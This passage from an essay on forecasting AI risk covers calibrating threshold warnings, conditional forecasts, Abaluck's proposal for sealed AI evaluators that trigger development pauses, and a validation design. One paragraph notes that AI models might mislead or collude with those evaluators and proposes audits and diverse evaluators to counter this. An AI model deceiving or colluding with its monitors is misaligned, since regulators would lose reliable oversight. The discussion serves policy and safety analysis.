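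Recommendations worked better than probabilities when the right choice was the one people would have made without a forecast, but worse when the forecast justified a different choice. In the 75-token game, for example, a player with no forecast should take the risk, so acting on a warning means switching to an expensive precaution. Recommendations to switch were also more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, which Bolton and Katok attribute to the false certainty of recommendations. Giving both the probability and the recommendation provided most of the benefits of each.

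In a second experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn (*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, 2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included a probability. This does not necessarily mean that including a probability reduced the cry-wolf effect, since people might comply more from the start and still lose trust at the same rate. Bolton and Katok provide more direct evidence that it does.

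Both experiments support attaching a number and a recommendation to a threshold warning. But Bolton and Katok's players saw correct probabilities and learned the outcome after every round. A regulator who sees three 40% warnings a year has no such chance to learn from experience, so the forecaster would have to explain in advance that 40% warnings usually turn out to be false alarms and are still worth heeding.

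### When action hides the outcome

If a warning leads a developer to cancel a release, nobody will find out whether the release would have caused harm. Suppose B gives 50 models a 20% chance of causing serious harm and 50 others a 60% chance, and regulators block the release of every model above 30%. Only B's 20% warnings can then be checked against outcomes. An evaluator who counts the blocked releases as "no harm" will find 50 warnings of 60% and no events, which will make B look like a terrible forecaster.

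A forecaster who tries to account for how people will respond to her forecast may find that no number is correct. Suppose a release has a 60% chance of causing harm without a precaution and 5% with it, and the developer takes the precaution whenever the published forecast exceeds 30%. Any forecast above 30% lowers the probability to 5%, while any forecast of 30% or less leaves it at 60%, so no single number she publishes will match the resulting probability.

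Sarma and colleagues discuss a forecast that had the opposite effect. Moore's law began as an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The industry then adopted it as a target, which helped make it come true. Forecasts of rapid AI progress could attract money and talent in the same way.

Warnings about a capability are less exposed to this problem. If a developer cancels a release, no one can observe what harm the release would have caused, but outsiders can still test whether the model can break into a network, provided the developer keeps it and gives them access. This isn't possible when the warning is about a model that does not exist yet. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the next model will cross a threshold and the developer stops training it, no one can find out whether it would have crossed the threshold.

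### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can give a separate probability for each course of action instead of a single number. In the example above, they would put the chance of harm at 60% if the developer releases the model without the precaution and 5% if it releases the model with it. These forecasts can both be right, and comparing them shows how much the precaution would reduce the risk. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking for conditional forecasts like these because a decision maker can't tell from a single 20% forecast whether her actions would change the risk.

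An evaluator can score only the forecast for the course of action that was chosen. If the developer takes the precaution, the 60% forecast for going without it can't be scored, even though the developer acted because of that forecast. Scores for "without precaution" forecasts come only from cases where people ignored the warning or where the probability was too low to make them act.

A perfectly calibrated conditional forecast can also give the wrong answer about a decision. Suppose a company has 100 models. If released without safeguards, half of them would each have a 10% chance of causing harm, and the other half a 50% chance. The company can partly tell which are which, and it releases 45 of the safer models and 5 of the more dangerous ones. The expected number of harmful releases is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 out of 50, so a forecaster without the company's information is calibrated if she gives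 each released model a 14% chance of causing harm. But if the company released all 100 models, 30% would be expected to cause harm. A regulator who took 14% as the danger of a typical model and told the company to stop screening would more than double the risk.

Randomly choosing which models to release would remove this bias, but nobody would release a possibly dangerous model that way. Researchers could instead randomise harmless decisions, such as which models get an extra month of testing, to see whether forecasters can predict the effects of a decision and not just the outcomes that usually accompany it.

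### Abaluck's proposal

Abaluck wants governments to use conditional forecasts to decide when AI development should stop. A government agency or outside body would build several forecasting systems, which he calls evaluators, on top of leading AI models. Each evaluator would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The evaluators would run in a secure environment with no outgoing network connection, so that one built on a company's model could not send other developers' secrets to that company.

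Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over one, three, six and twelve months if current and planned work continued. The agency would see these probabilities on a dashboard, along with sealed explanations for regulators. A rule fixed in advance would combine the risks into one headline figure. When the figure passed a set level, developers would have to pause work on frontier models while people carried out an extensive audit. Work could resume once the forecast chance of disaster if it resumed had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

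Most existing policies respond after a model has shown a dangerous ability in tests. Abaluck argues that by then a more dangerous ability may already exist without having been measured. The main attraction of evaluators that read research notes is that they might predict such an ability before it appears.

The rules for combining and restarting need more work. One option he mentions is to use the highest individual risk as the headline figure. Suppose there are five independent risks, each truly 5%, and the evaluators' estimates fall anywhere between 2% and 8%. The highest estimate will average 7%, which is too high for any one risk and far below the 23% chance that at least one of the five disasters happens.

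The waiting period before a restart guards against random fluctuations in the forecasts. Suppose the limit is 10%, the true risk stays at 12%, and monthly estimates typically err by three points, with independent errors. Over a year-long pause, there is a 97% chance that at least one estimate falls below 10%. Requiring three consecutive months below the limit cuts the chance of a mistaken restart to about 12%. However long the wait, an evaluator that overlooks the same danger every month could still allow a restart.

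Abaluck leaves the trigger level for separate analysis. He thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly demand action, and that much lower probabilities might too. He accepts that regulators would ideally know how each possible intervention would change the risk. Because that depends on the details of the intervention, he settles for forecasts that can show that action is needed but not which action. This limits their use to a regulator applying the cost–loss rule, who has to know how much harm a pause would prevent.

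Disasters are too rare to show whether the evaluators are calibrated. Abaluck therefore wants to test them first on validation events, frequent and checkable events related to the rare ones. His examples include:

- the release dates of new models and their scores on benchmarks before release
- security incidents short of a disaster
- how much a model can speed up the training of other models
- whether a model can persuade people to buy a product or exercise that day, on a fixed budget

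The evaluators would have to do better than superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions. Until they did, superforecasters would supplement them with less frequent forecasts. AI systems have since roughly matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, but those contests did not test forecasts of disasters or forecasts made with inside access.

Some of these events are much better tests than others. An evaluator with access to a company's files could predict a release date by finding the schedule, which would show little beyond the value of access. Forecasting how far a model will speed up training is closer to the real task because nobody inside the company knows the answer either.

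Companies might also hide information to avoid a pause, and AI models might learn to mislead the evaluators or collude with them. Abaluck proposes audits, heavy penalties for concealment, and several evaluators of different origin, unknown to the developers. He does not expect these measures to prevent all evasion by AI models and wants the evaluators to allow for the rest in their forecasts. The forecasts would then depend partly on the evaluators' judgement of how much they had failed to see, which would be very hard to check.

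### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this use of forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability can be justified in only three ways. It can come from past cases, but none resemble human extinction caused by AI. It can come from a reliable theory, as with asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. Or it can rest on a forecaster's judgement, but then the public needs some reason to trust her.

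Judgements of the chance of extinction from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to read off the chart. These figures differ by a factor of at least 100, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a good record of predicting one kind of event doesn't show that a forecaster can predict another. If someone who had predicted elections well announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe her because of her election record. They add that ordinary scores barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating small risks. They compare a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate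 that reliably telling the two apart, using forecasts of every kind of event, would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

They overstate the case in concluding that such exaggeration is undetectable. The two forecasters agree on most of those millions of forecasts, so an evaluator who looked only at the forecasts of 1% would need far fewer. If the true risks were one in a million, about 300 independent forecasts would probably pass without an event, which would happen less than 5% of the time if 1% were correct. But nobody can assemble 300 independent questions resembling human extinction, so the exaggeration remains hard to detect in practice.

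Threshold warnings in the middle of the scale are easier to validate because they can be compared with earlier models, the outcomes can arrive within months, and a few dozen independent cases can expose a serious error. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and say that success with some milestones is evidence of skill with others. They worry that the outcomes are ambiguous, or precise but unimportant, such as exam scores that reveal little about real work. Both faults appear in the definitions of capability thresholds.

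Their main objection also applies when someone has to act on a warning. A 40% warning gives only the probability that the model has the ability. To set a threshold for action, a regulator also has to estimate how much harm would follow, and experts' estimates can easily differ by a factor of 100. Suppose estimates of the average harm from leaving a capable model unprotected run from $100 million to $10 billion. Extra safeguards that cost $10 million would have a threshold between 0.1% and 10%, so a 40% warning justifies them on any of these estimates. A delay that costs $1 billion would have a threshold of 10% on the highest estimate, but on the lowest it would cost more than the harm it prevents, so no probability could justify it.

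The objection is therefore weak against cheap precautions triggered by threshold warnings but strong against Abaluck's pause, which is expensive and depends directly on the probability of a disaster. This is close to their own view that governments should prefer policies that help across the whole range of risk estimates. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

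### A design for validation

A test of threshold warnings needs numerical forecasts, verifiable outcomes, and results that are available even when the warnings lead to action. The following design would test a group of human or AI forecasters on warnings about new models from several developers.

Before testing starts on a model, each forecaster privately sends a probability for every question to an outside registrar, who records the time. The group may then discuss its forecasts and send a second set. The registrar publishes the analysis plan in advance, including the bins for any diagram, the range of action thresholds and the main test of calibration. Nobody can later drop an embarrassing forecast or choose a more flattering test.

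**Events.** Outsiders write five questions about each model. For example:

- Will it gain administrator control of at least three of ten listed networks?
- Will it do better than the median expert on unpublished problems in laboratory troubleshooting?
- Will it speed up a piece of training code more than the best of five engineers can in a week?
- Will outside testers get past its safeguards within 40 hours?
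- Will it raise more money in real donations than a professional fundraiser?

The outsiders choose pass marks that a separate panel thinks have between about a 20% and 80% chance of being met. Otherwise most forecasts would fall near 0% or 100% and be of little use for checking the middle of the scale. Every forecast counts, including those outside that range, so forecasters can't avoid being assessed on a question by giving an extreme answer.

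The developer agrees to keep each model and let the testers use it for six months, even if it cancels the release. If the developer breaks the agreement, the registrar publishes two scores, one counting the missing outcomes as "yes" and the other counting them as "no". A developer could otherwise improve its record by withholding the models that did worst.

Two judges from outside the company independently use the test logs to settle each question, without seeing the forecasts or the developer's name. If they disagree, a third judge decides. The registrar publishes how often the first two disagree. The testers also examine a few older models with well-known abilities, without knowing which models these are, to measure how often the tests miss an ability or detect one that isn't there.

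The number of models needed depends on the size of the error that matters and on how strongly the outcomes are correlated. The table uses the sample-size formula from the section on testing calibration, with an assumed correlation of 0.3 between outcomes of questions about the same model. The last column adds a correlation of 0.02 between outcomes of questions about different models, as might arise if all developers adopted the same new training method.

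| Error to detect | Independent questions | Models needed if models are unrelated | Models needed with the added correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% stated, 60% true | 19 | 9 | 13 |
| 50% stated, 70% true | 47 | 21 | 329 |

The first test is feasible because four developers that each submitted three models a year would supply 13 models in just over a year. The second is infeasible if there is even a slight correlation across the whole industry, because more models would then add almost no new information. Both tests would take longer with a record spread across the scale.

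Working in rounds should make forecast errors less correlated, because forecasters who learn the results for one group of models can account for an unexpected jump in ability before they forecast the next group. The evaluator can then use the betting test and average the bets within each round.

Warnings that fail a test can still be used. If warnings of 25% come true about 40% of the time, a developer whose precaution costs 3 units and prevents a loss of 10 should start taking it at a stated 25%. The registrar should then check in later rounds that the error has stayed the same.
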